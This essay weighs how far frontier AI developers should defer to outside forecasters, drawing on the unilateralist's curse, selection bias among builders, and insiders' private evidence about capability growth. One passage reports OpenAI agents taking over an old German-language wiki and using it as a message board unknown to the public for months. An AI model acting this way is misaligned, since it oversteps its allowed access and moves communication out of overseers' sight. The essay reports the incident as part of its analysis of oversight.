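# How much weight AI developers should give to outside forecasters and researchers

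## Who the outsiders are and what they cannot see

A frontier developer is a company that can build AI at the current limit of capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Before the company trains a new system, uses it for its own research or sells access to it, its leaders have to judge how likely the system is to do serious harm. Academics, forecasters, government institutes and independent researchers also publish estimates of the risk from advanced AI, although none of them could build such a system or hold one back. When the developer believes its next system is safe enough and respected outsiders disagree, it has to decide how much weight to give them. Weight here means the share of the developer's final estimate that comes from outsiders rather than from its own judgement.

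Anthropic and OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Since many employees had doubts, a developer's "own judgement" in practice means its leadership's judgement, and some of its staff may agree more with the outside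 critics.

### The kinds of outsider

Academics work mainly from released models and published papers. They can examine open-weight models most closely, because anyone may download the trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The models that leading companies run privately are further ahead still.

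A superforecaster is a generalist who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought superforecasters together with domain experts in two large exercises: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025. Participants work from the news, the research literature and whatever products they can buy. But such panels also include some insiders. Of the 76 industry experts on LEAP's early panel, 20 worked for one of five leading AI companies.

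Government safety institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, see more than most other outsiders. They test some models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let them attack non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But they do not see everything a company's own safety team sees, and they seldom have as long to look.

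Independent researchers vary widely in how much information they can access. Some write from public evidence alone, while companies have let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read internal data and interview staff. Access can differ even within one organisation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed her METR colleagues' study of Anthropic without having seen the unredacted version. Other researchers learn from collaborating with company staff. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quoted Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that companies have often run models internally without deploying safeguards, a claim that readers without such contacts can hardly check.

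Former employees know how an AI developer works and what internal evidence it had when they left. Their knowledge then becomes outdated, and confidentiality terms may keep them from sharing it.

### Levels of access

Access is what an outsider may see or test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

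With black-box access, an evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and reads its output, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text, and lets the evaluator train the model further on data they choose. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter all of the model's internal computations. The difference matters because nobody can try every possible input. An evaluator who can only ask questions may miss a dangerous ability that further training would have revealed, and so pass a model that should have failed.

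Information covers training data, the tools and instructions a deployed model works with, the company's own test results and its safety measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can run their existing tests, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that broke.

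To judge a company rather than just a model, an outsider also needs what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access: training details, source code, logs and organisational documents. Developers mostly decide how much of this access to grant. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI granted an unusual amount for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), letting METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Each company chose which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and until it had approved those facts, it could have withdrawn without any public notice.

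### What developers hold privately, and for how long

The most important thing outsiders lack is access to unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only internally generates none of the user reports, press coverage, independent analysis or scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does.

Developers also have the results of internal tests, details of their training methods and measurements of how far AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic showed METR much of this in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The list includes figures on pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large bodies of data) and on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal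 models, analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic's February risk report had already relied on such private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions internal test suites for AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models.

Some of this material comes out later, at very different speeds. Models have come out fairly quickly. Developers use them internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber-attack abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The internal models that METR examined in February and March 2026 were no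 longer significantly ahead of the best publicly documented models by 19 May, according to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). That suggests a lag of two or three months.

The lag in outsiders' access to models may grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs, in which case outsiders would be testing the cheaper models.

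Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but news of failures comes out less regularly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described unwanted behaviour that the company had seen while using a model internally and that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI had announced the model's success on a famous mathematical problem about two months earlier. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They were active there in May 2026. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts that the public learned of this only around September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. Californian law now requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that the law does not specify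 what information about the models developers must disclose.

The public tends to see conclusions about how much AI speeds up research without the evidence behind them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

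Outsiders learned of the difference about three months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That reason applies especially to training methods, which may never be made public.

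### What a probability of catastrophe is

A probability of catastrophe is how strongly someone expects a defined disaster, such as human extinction, by a certain date. It also depends on some assumption about what governments and companies will do in the meantime. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated events, about five of them happen. Published figures usually cover AI as a whole over decades, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much that system would add to the risk compared with holding it back.

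Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rests on judgement. Nobody can calculate it from past AI catastrophes. Nobody can measure it directly either, because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to test in the usual way, by comparing stated probabilities with what happened. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in the XPT, AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, the experts will have given that outcome 97 per cent and the superforecasters 99.62 per cent. The result would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03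 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Extinction would favour the experts by nearly 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

The outcomes of a hundred independent risks of the same kind would be a much better test of which group's estimate is more accurate. The chance of seeing no disasters would be about 5 per cent if each risk had a 3 per cent chance of causing one, and about 68 per cent if each had a 0.38 per cent chance. No such set of outcomes is available, and a developer deciding about its next model cannot wait until 2100 for even one.

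### Bias, noise and the power to act

Bias is error that pushes a person's or group's estimates in one direction, perhaps because they would profit from a low number, or because an organisation attracts people who already hold a certain view. Noise is error that scatters estimates around the truth, as happens when each person is missing different information. A kitchen scale is biased if it always reads 20 grams heavy, and noisy if it gives a different reading each time you weigh the same object.

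Averaging many estimates reduces their noise but not the bias they share. If *n* people share a bias *b*, and their individual noise is independent with a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. With 25 forecasters, the noise in the average is a fifth of one person's, but the bias is unchanged.

Missing information does not always act like random noise, though, because people who lack the same facts can all make the same mistake. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. All of the forecasts then moved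 in the same direction. Mowshowitz thinks people should not have been surprised, because insiders had been saying publicly that progress was fast, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published with a model six weeks before. However, that document came out after the August forecasts, and outsiders could do little to check what insiders said.

Besides lacking evidence, outsiders have no power to build or withhold a frontier system. A professor who misjudges how dangerous a system is cannot launch or stop it unless someone with authority comes to agree, whereas a developer that underestimates the danger can go ahead with the launch.

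A developer that proceeds stands to gain revenue, investment and standing, and may lose them to a rival if it waits. The typical outsider, who has no power over the decision, also has no stake in it beyond the share in AI's benefits and dangers that everyone has. There are exceptions. Former employees may still own shares, and METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its assessment.

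There are broadly three positions on how a developer should treat outsiders' estimates. The heavy-weight position is that the developer should move its own estimate most of the way towards theirs. The light-weight position is that it should stay close to its own estimate. The third is that it should let outsiders' evidence and arguments change its mind, but give little or no weight to their probabilities.

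## The case for heavy weight: those who can build are selected for optimism

The case for giving outsiders heavy weight rests largely on an argument about who ends up able to build a frontier system. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to spend years acquiring the means to build it than people who expect it to do harm. The leaders of frontier developers may therefore be too optimistic as a group, even if each of them is honest and well informed. If so, a developer that consults only itself and its rivals will miss the views of people who stayed out of the field because of their doubts.

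### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) supplies the mathematics for this argument. It models several agents, any one of whom can take an action that would affect everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if it judges that the action would do more good than harm, but their judgements contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if one agent overrates it badly enough, whatever the others decide. One example is a scheme to cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Twenty countries could do it and nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and changes the climate for all of them.

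Call *p* the chance that any one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one. An agent holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and if the errors are independent, all *N* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the action's true value is −1, where anything below zero is harmful, and the agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts only if its error is greater than +1, so *p*, the chance that it acts, is about 0.16. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten, even though each agent's own chance of acting stays the same. On average, the most optimistic of five agents estimates the value at about +0.16, which is 1.16 too high, while the average of all five estimates stays around −1.

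Economists call a similar pattern in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high. The agents in the 2016 model care about the common good rather than profit, but the one who acts is likely to be wrong for the same reason. The model also assumes that the agents have no shared bias. If financial incentives raised every estimate by 0.5, *p* would rise to 31 per cent and the chance that at least one of four agents acts would rise to 77 per cent.

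Something close to this happened with a language model in 2019. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 that February and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Connor Leahy, a student, trained his own copy of the largest version but decided against publishing it after discussing it with others. (He acknowledged in his *Addendum* that the copy had turned out much weaker than the original.) Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University then made another copy and released it. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could work only if such models were difficult to replicate. Nobody has shown that the release did serious harm, so the Brown team may well have been right. But its decision alone was enough to make such a model public, despite the caution of OpenAI and Leahy. *Superintelligence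 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may also determine the outcome when far more powerful systems are developed.

Bidders who know about the winner's curse bid less than their own estimate. An agent can protect itself in a similar way by asking what the action would be worth if all the other agents had decided against it, since only then does its own decision change anything. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious agents should be when the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, each of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

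*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the formula applies only to agents who don't reason this way. Suppose fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether publication would do good. If they all follow their own impressions, a harmful paper comes out about 99 per cent of the time. If each allows for the possibility of being the lone optimist, the figure falls to about 43 per cent, though they also sometimes suppress a useful paper. A majority vote would bring it down to about 2 per cent. A developer that knows about the curse can therefore discount its own optimism without consulting anybody, but it will do far better if it finds out what others think.

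### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a voting rule that gives a vote to everyone capable of taking the action. They note that some people are incapable only because they once judged the action a bad idea and so never built up the capacity. Excluding them biases the vote towards those who thought well enough of the action to prepare for it. Limiting the vote in this way may therefore be "epistemically, as well as morally, problematic".

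They mention other grounds for widening the group, which could take in everyone competent to judge or everyone the action would affect. If two of three capable agents favoured an action and nearly all of the millions affected opposed it, a vote among the three would seem a poor way to decide.

There are also grounds for narrowing the group whose judgments count. Suppose five countries could carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants a vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair to the others, who have given up some of their freedom to decide, and excluding it would give it a reason to join the agreement. By this reasoning, a developer that would launch regardless has a weaker claim to influence its rivals' decisions. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, but note that the agents capable of acting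 are often easy to identify.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, gave another reason for caution about widening the group. Outsiders may lack a crucial fact, and it may be impossible to tell them. For example, people who don't know a method of making HIV spread through the air cannot fully judge whether to publish it, and explaining it to them would amount to publication. They suggest that the experts should imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. A developer with secret training methods could do the same, but it would be guessing what informed critics would say, and if it is too hopeful about its system, it may also be too hopeful about what they would say.

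Daniel Ellsberg's case shows how much the choice of voters can matter. Ellsberg had a high security clearance and leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought such a leak would do harm, so a vote among the people able to leak the papers would have stopped him. A vote that included the American public or opponents of the war might have gone the other way.

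In Ellsberg's case, outsiders would have favoured action, whereas supporters of heavy weight mostly expect outsiders to favour restraint on AI. But the reason for consulting them is similar. People who thought military secrets belonged in the newspapers were unlikely to seek or keep a security clearance, just as people who think advanced AI would be lethal are unlikely to found a company to build it.

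### How selection shifts the average

The earlier numbers can show the size of the effect. Suppose that many organisations could become AI developers, that the true value of building is again −1, and that each organisation's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If only the half with the higher estimates go on to build, their average estimate is about −0.2, which makes the project look nearly harmless. The half that stay out have an average estimate of about −1.8, which is too pessimistic. The average across both halves is the true value of −1.

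Some of these builders still think that the project would do slight harm. They might build anyway, perhaps to have the option of launching later. If organisations go ahead only when they expect a benefit, there are fewer builders and they are more hopeful:

| Who goes on to build | Share who build | Builders' average | Average of those who stay out | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an estimate above −1 | 50% | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1 |
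| Those with an estimate above 0 | 16% | +0.5 | −1.3 | −1 |

In the second case, an average that counts every organisation equally gives 84 per cent of the weight to those that chose not to build. A builder that understood its position would move its estimate most of the way towards theirs.

A vote among the builders would still be biased towards launching. If five organisations from the whole field voted on a launch with a true value of −1, a majority would favour it about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent if all five came from the more optimistic half.

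Selection can make even people who reason well too optimistic. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that a rational person who picks the course that looks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) studied investors who judge a new project by the returns on similar projects that went ahead. They never see how the rejected projects would have done, so they expect too much and overinvest. A developer that reasons from its own past launches could make the same mistake, because that record leaves out the systems it thought too risky to release.

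Selection can also continue after hiring, because when alarmed employees resign, the remaining staff are on average more hopeful. This selection is far from complete, since Mills found many worried employees still at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. Even so, the effect suggests that a developer should ask why people left before treating agreement among the remaining staff as evidence.

### What the builders are optimistic about

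Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, apply the selection argument to AI companies in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that some people already feared in 2015 that superintelligent AI would be very hard to control, and that none of those people founded OpenAI. According to them, nearly all the people who now run the leading companies had heard the arguments, many from Yudkowsky or Soares in person, and had persuaded themselves that building it would be acceptable. In another supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they say that anyone who has not started an AI company has "a large credibility advantage" over those who have. They advise policymakers to consult independent researchers, outside scientists and business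 leaders with no stake in the race.

Company leaders' public statements do not fit this account neatly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. These are different questions, and a civilisational catastrophe need not kill everyone, but the gap is very wide. If Amodei moved his estimate most of the way towards the superforecasters', he would probably become less cautious. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the leaders' figures are still too low, and that some leaders may not believe the numbers they give.

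Perhaps the people who go on to build are unusually confident in themselves and not unusually hopeful about AI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race between two developers in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of launching and *D* the damage from a catastrophe. Let *s* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its own system would be safe, and *r* its estimate for its rival's. The advantage of launching first over letting the rival launch is then

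*sV* − *I* + *D*(*s* − *r*)

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium. If a developer thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 per cent, a catastrophe with damage of 100 adds 10 to the advantage of going first, and one with damage of 1,000 adds 100. A developer that trusts itself more than its rival therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Both developers may believe they are the safer one, although they cannot both be right.

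Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas here the developer acts because it thinks it matters who builds the AI. Some developers may build even though they don't trust themselves more than they trust other developers. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Elon Musk as saying in 2025 that he held back for years, then realised that advanced AI was coming whether or not he took part.

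If developers are mostly too confident about being safer than their rivals, or too ready to believe that holding back would change nothing, an outsider's estimate of the total risk from AI does not address the mistake. A developer would do better to ask outsiders how its safety work compares with its rivals' and how the rivals would respond if it waited. Tan's model can't be used to answer these questions because it takes the developers' beliefs about each other as given. It also assumes that the loser gets nothing, which makes the pressure to launch first stronger than in a market where several companies could prosper.

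### Which outsiders the argument covers

The selection argument applies best to people who had a real chance to build, considered it, and declined because they expected harm. They include researchers who turned down jobs at frontier developers for that reason and employees who resigned over safety. Leahy is a smaller-scale example because he chose not to release his copy of GPT-2. Such people are probably few compared with those who publish opinions about AI risk.

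Most superforecasters never had the choice of building AI, so their absence from the industry is not evidence of what they thought of it, and they cannot stand in for the missing pessimists. They may still be useful because they were not selected by their opinion of AI. In the example above, a group not selected by opinion would have an average estimate of −1, which needs no correction. Mixing that group equally with the more hopeful half of organisations would give −0.6, which is still too high, so the developer would do better to rely on the unselected group alone. This conclusion relies on the model's assumption that outsiders and builders are equally well informed, whereas real outsiders see much less.

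Many academics also stayed out for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring university work, specialising in something else, or doubting that the technology would succeed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were the least concerned about catastrophe. Academics who have never considered the danger cannot have decided against building because of it. Would-be founders who failed to raise enough money did want to build, so as a group they may be as hopeful as those who succeeded, and adding their estimates would leave the skew in place.

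Other outsiders stay out of the companies because of their opinions, and those opinions are too gloomy on average. People tend to take up AI safety research if they already think the danger is serious. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges this about its own sample, since everyone approached for an interview accepted to some degree that AI posed an existential risk. In the numerical example, a developer that replaced its own estimate with the average of those who had stayed out would move from −0.2 to −1.8 and be just as far from the truth, so it needs both groups.

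A developer could also overcorrect by listening to whichever outsider is most alarmed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Suppose a launch has a true value of +1, and ten outsiders with the same random errors as before can each veto it. The chance that at least one would wrongly block it is 82 per cent. The argument therefore supports giving weight to the average or middle view of a broad group, but not giving individuals a veto.

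### When acting alone has turned out well

History seems to offer a strong objection to deferring to others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by going against the prevailing opinion or rules of their time. They include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. The post argues that punishment, group loyalty and the loss of jobs and funding already put heavy pressure on people to conform, and that adding a principle of deference would slow progress almost everywhere.

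Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is not clear that following their principle in the past would have made the world better. In the working paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential to authority that a tendency towards rash independence did some good by counteracting this. In the working paper, they add that humanity may in effect have made one long bet on science and been lucky.

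These replies have different implications for a developer now. If the past was luck, developers should start deferring more. If independence made up for excessive conformity, deferring more would help only where that conformity has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it has faded in science, where prizes go to those who are original and first. The same is probably true of frontier AI companies, which can lose customers and investors by falling behind. The historical examples also differ from an AI launch in how much harm a mistake would have done. A hospital could have stopped the handwashing if Semmelweis had been wrong, and Petrov's decision was an act of restraint. According to the post, some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but the harms there are already widely understood. With advanced AI, insiders and outsiders disagree about the size of the harm.

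Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives a more practical way to tell when the curse matters. Society has often built protections that make individual overconfidence harmless or even useful. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse is most serious where such protections are weak, and Armstrong names three such cases: small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would fit all three. The European Union's code of practice and California's reporting law have since introduced some regulation, but developers still decide how much most outsiders can see. Armstrong also warns against relying on friendly reviewers. When critics challenged scientists over experiments on dangerous flu viruses,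 the scientists tended to fall back on internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities. A developer that chooses its own outside advisers could easily do the same.

Even where the curse is serious, a developer need not always change its estimate of the risk. One remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is to "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that an agent keeps its own opinion of an action but lets the group decide whether to take it. A developer could believe that its system is safe and still agree not to launch while most informed outsiders disagree. Outsiders would then have a great deal of influence over the decision without affecting the developer's risk estimate.

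## The case for light weight: outsiders judge from older and thinner evidence

Supporters of the light-weight position reject the selection argument's assumption that builders and outsiders know the same things. They may grant that a developer's staff are too hopeful, but they argue that the staff know what the newest systems can do, whereas outsiders judge from systems that the staff have already replaced. If so, a developer that moved most of the way towards outsiders' estimates would reduce its bias but discard its best information.

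### The claim that insiders see further

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this claim in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, could see what was coming, and that he was one of them. According to Fortune (2025), he hoped to alert governments and investors, much as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial stake in his forecasts.

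By 2026, insiders were mostly warning the public about what they saw. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, recounts that Amodei added in September that AI systems were already helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. Days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports both statements and treats such warnings as marketing by a company that sells itself on safety.

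Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, a forecaster outside the companies, on what outsiders miss. Wildeford says the recent acceleration shows up only in figures that include the companies' unreleased models. He adds that companies run AI on roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, so they can do more even with the same model.

### How a short delay becomes a large error

A developer's staff get the best evidence about a new system by training it and working with it, and outsiders see part of that evidence weeks or months later. If capability grows quickly in the meantime, an outsider's estimate of current risk is partly about an older system.

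Suppose capability doubles every *T* months and outsiders see each system *L* months late. The system inside the company is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the one outsiders know. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every four months. At that pace, the company's system has 1.7 times the time horizon of the one outsiders know if the delay is three months, and 2.8 times if it is six. If time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is closer to the average from 2019 to 2025, a three-month delay would mean a factor of only 1.3.

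In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made on 14 January, when the best model METR had measured could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. She had predicted that this task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. Anthropic's staff were probably using that model when she made the forecast. But the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weak evidence of how far off she was.

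Outsiders can make a much larger mistake if they miss a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a dangerous ability is eight doublings away. At four months per doubling, it arrives in 32 months, and an outsider whose information is three months old will be wrong by about three months. But if the doubling time has fallen to two months and only insiders know, the ability arrives in 16 months and the outsider is wrong by 16 months.

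Private evidence helped reveal a change of pace at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The internal models ruled that out. Including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 times its historical rate to about 1.9 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8, so the change is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR also wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

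### What private evidence says about catastrophe

Knowing what a system can do is only part of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance that a system dangerous enough to cause one arrives by a given date. Let *b* be the chance that, if it does, its developer loses control of it or someone misuses it, and *c* the chance that society then fails to contain the damage. The chance of a catastrophe is *a* × *b* × *c*.

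Suppose an outsider puts these at 40, 20 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 1.6 per cent. If secret test results convinced her that the system was certain to arrive, *a* would rise to 100 per cent and her overall estimate to 4 per cent. Evidence about *a* alone could not raise the estimate further. That is a two-and-a-half-fold increase, much smaller than the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT.

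Developers have private evidence about *b*, such as unpublished tests of whether their models follow instructions and records of what went wrong during internal use. They know less about *c*, which depends on governments, other companies and the public. Their evidence is still somewhat relevant to *c*, because faster progress leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

Aschenbrenner's essay offers a rough test of how well an insider's foresight about technology extends to politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He had expected governments to treat AI as a security matter, but commercial deals and looser export controls suggest otherwise. This is one man's record, and other insiders may understand politics better. Amodei claimed no special knowledge of the subject. In the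 January essay, he called it deeply unclear whether political and social institutions were mature enough to handle the power AI would bring.

Each developer is also an outsider to its rivals. Anthropic's staff cannot test OpenAI's unreleased models, even though a rival's mistake could cause the catastrophe they fear. METR tested the internal models of four companies in early 2026, so in some respects it saw more of the industry than any one of those companies could.

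Insiders also have to extrapolate when they judge systems that nobody has built yet. If a dangerous system is five years away and capability doubles every four months, 15 doublings lie ahead, and an outsider whose information is three months old has missed less than one of them. But for a decision about next month's launch, those three months may cover everything new about the system. The case for giving outsiders little weight is therefore much more persuasive about a particular launch than about the chance of extinction by 2100.

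Leaders may see things that most staff do not, but when some of a developer's own employees, like those Mills described, share its critics' doubts, the developer can hardly blame all the disagreement on the critics' ignorance.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project was unusually well qualified to work out what was happening inside the companies. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and that his colleague Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a research institute. If talent and past experience inside a company could make up for missing evidence, this group should have managed it.

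The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved with the public evidence for most of the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.) *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's published measurements and the performance of new models. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident.

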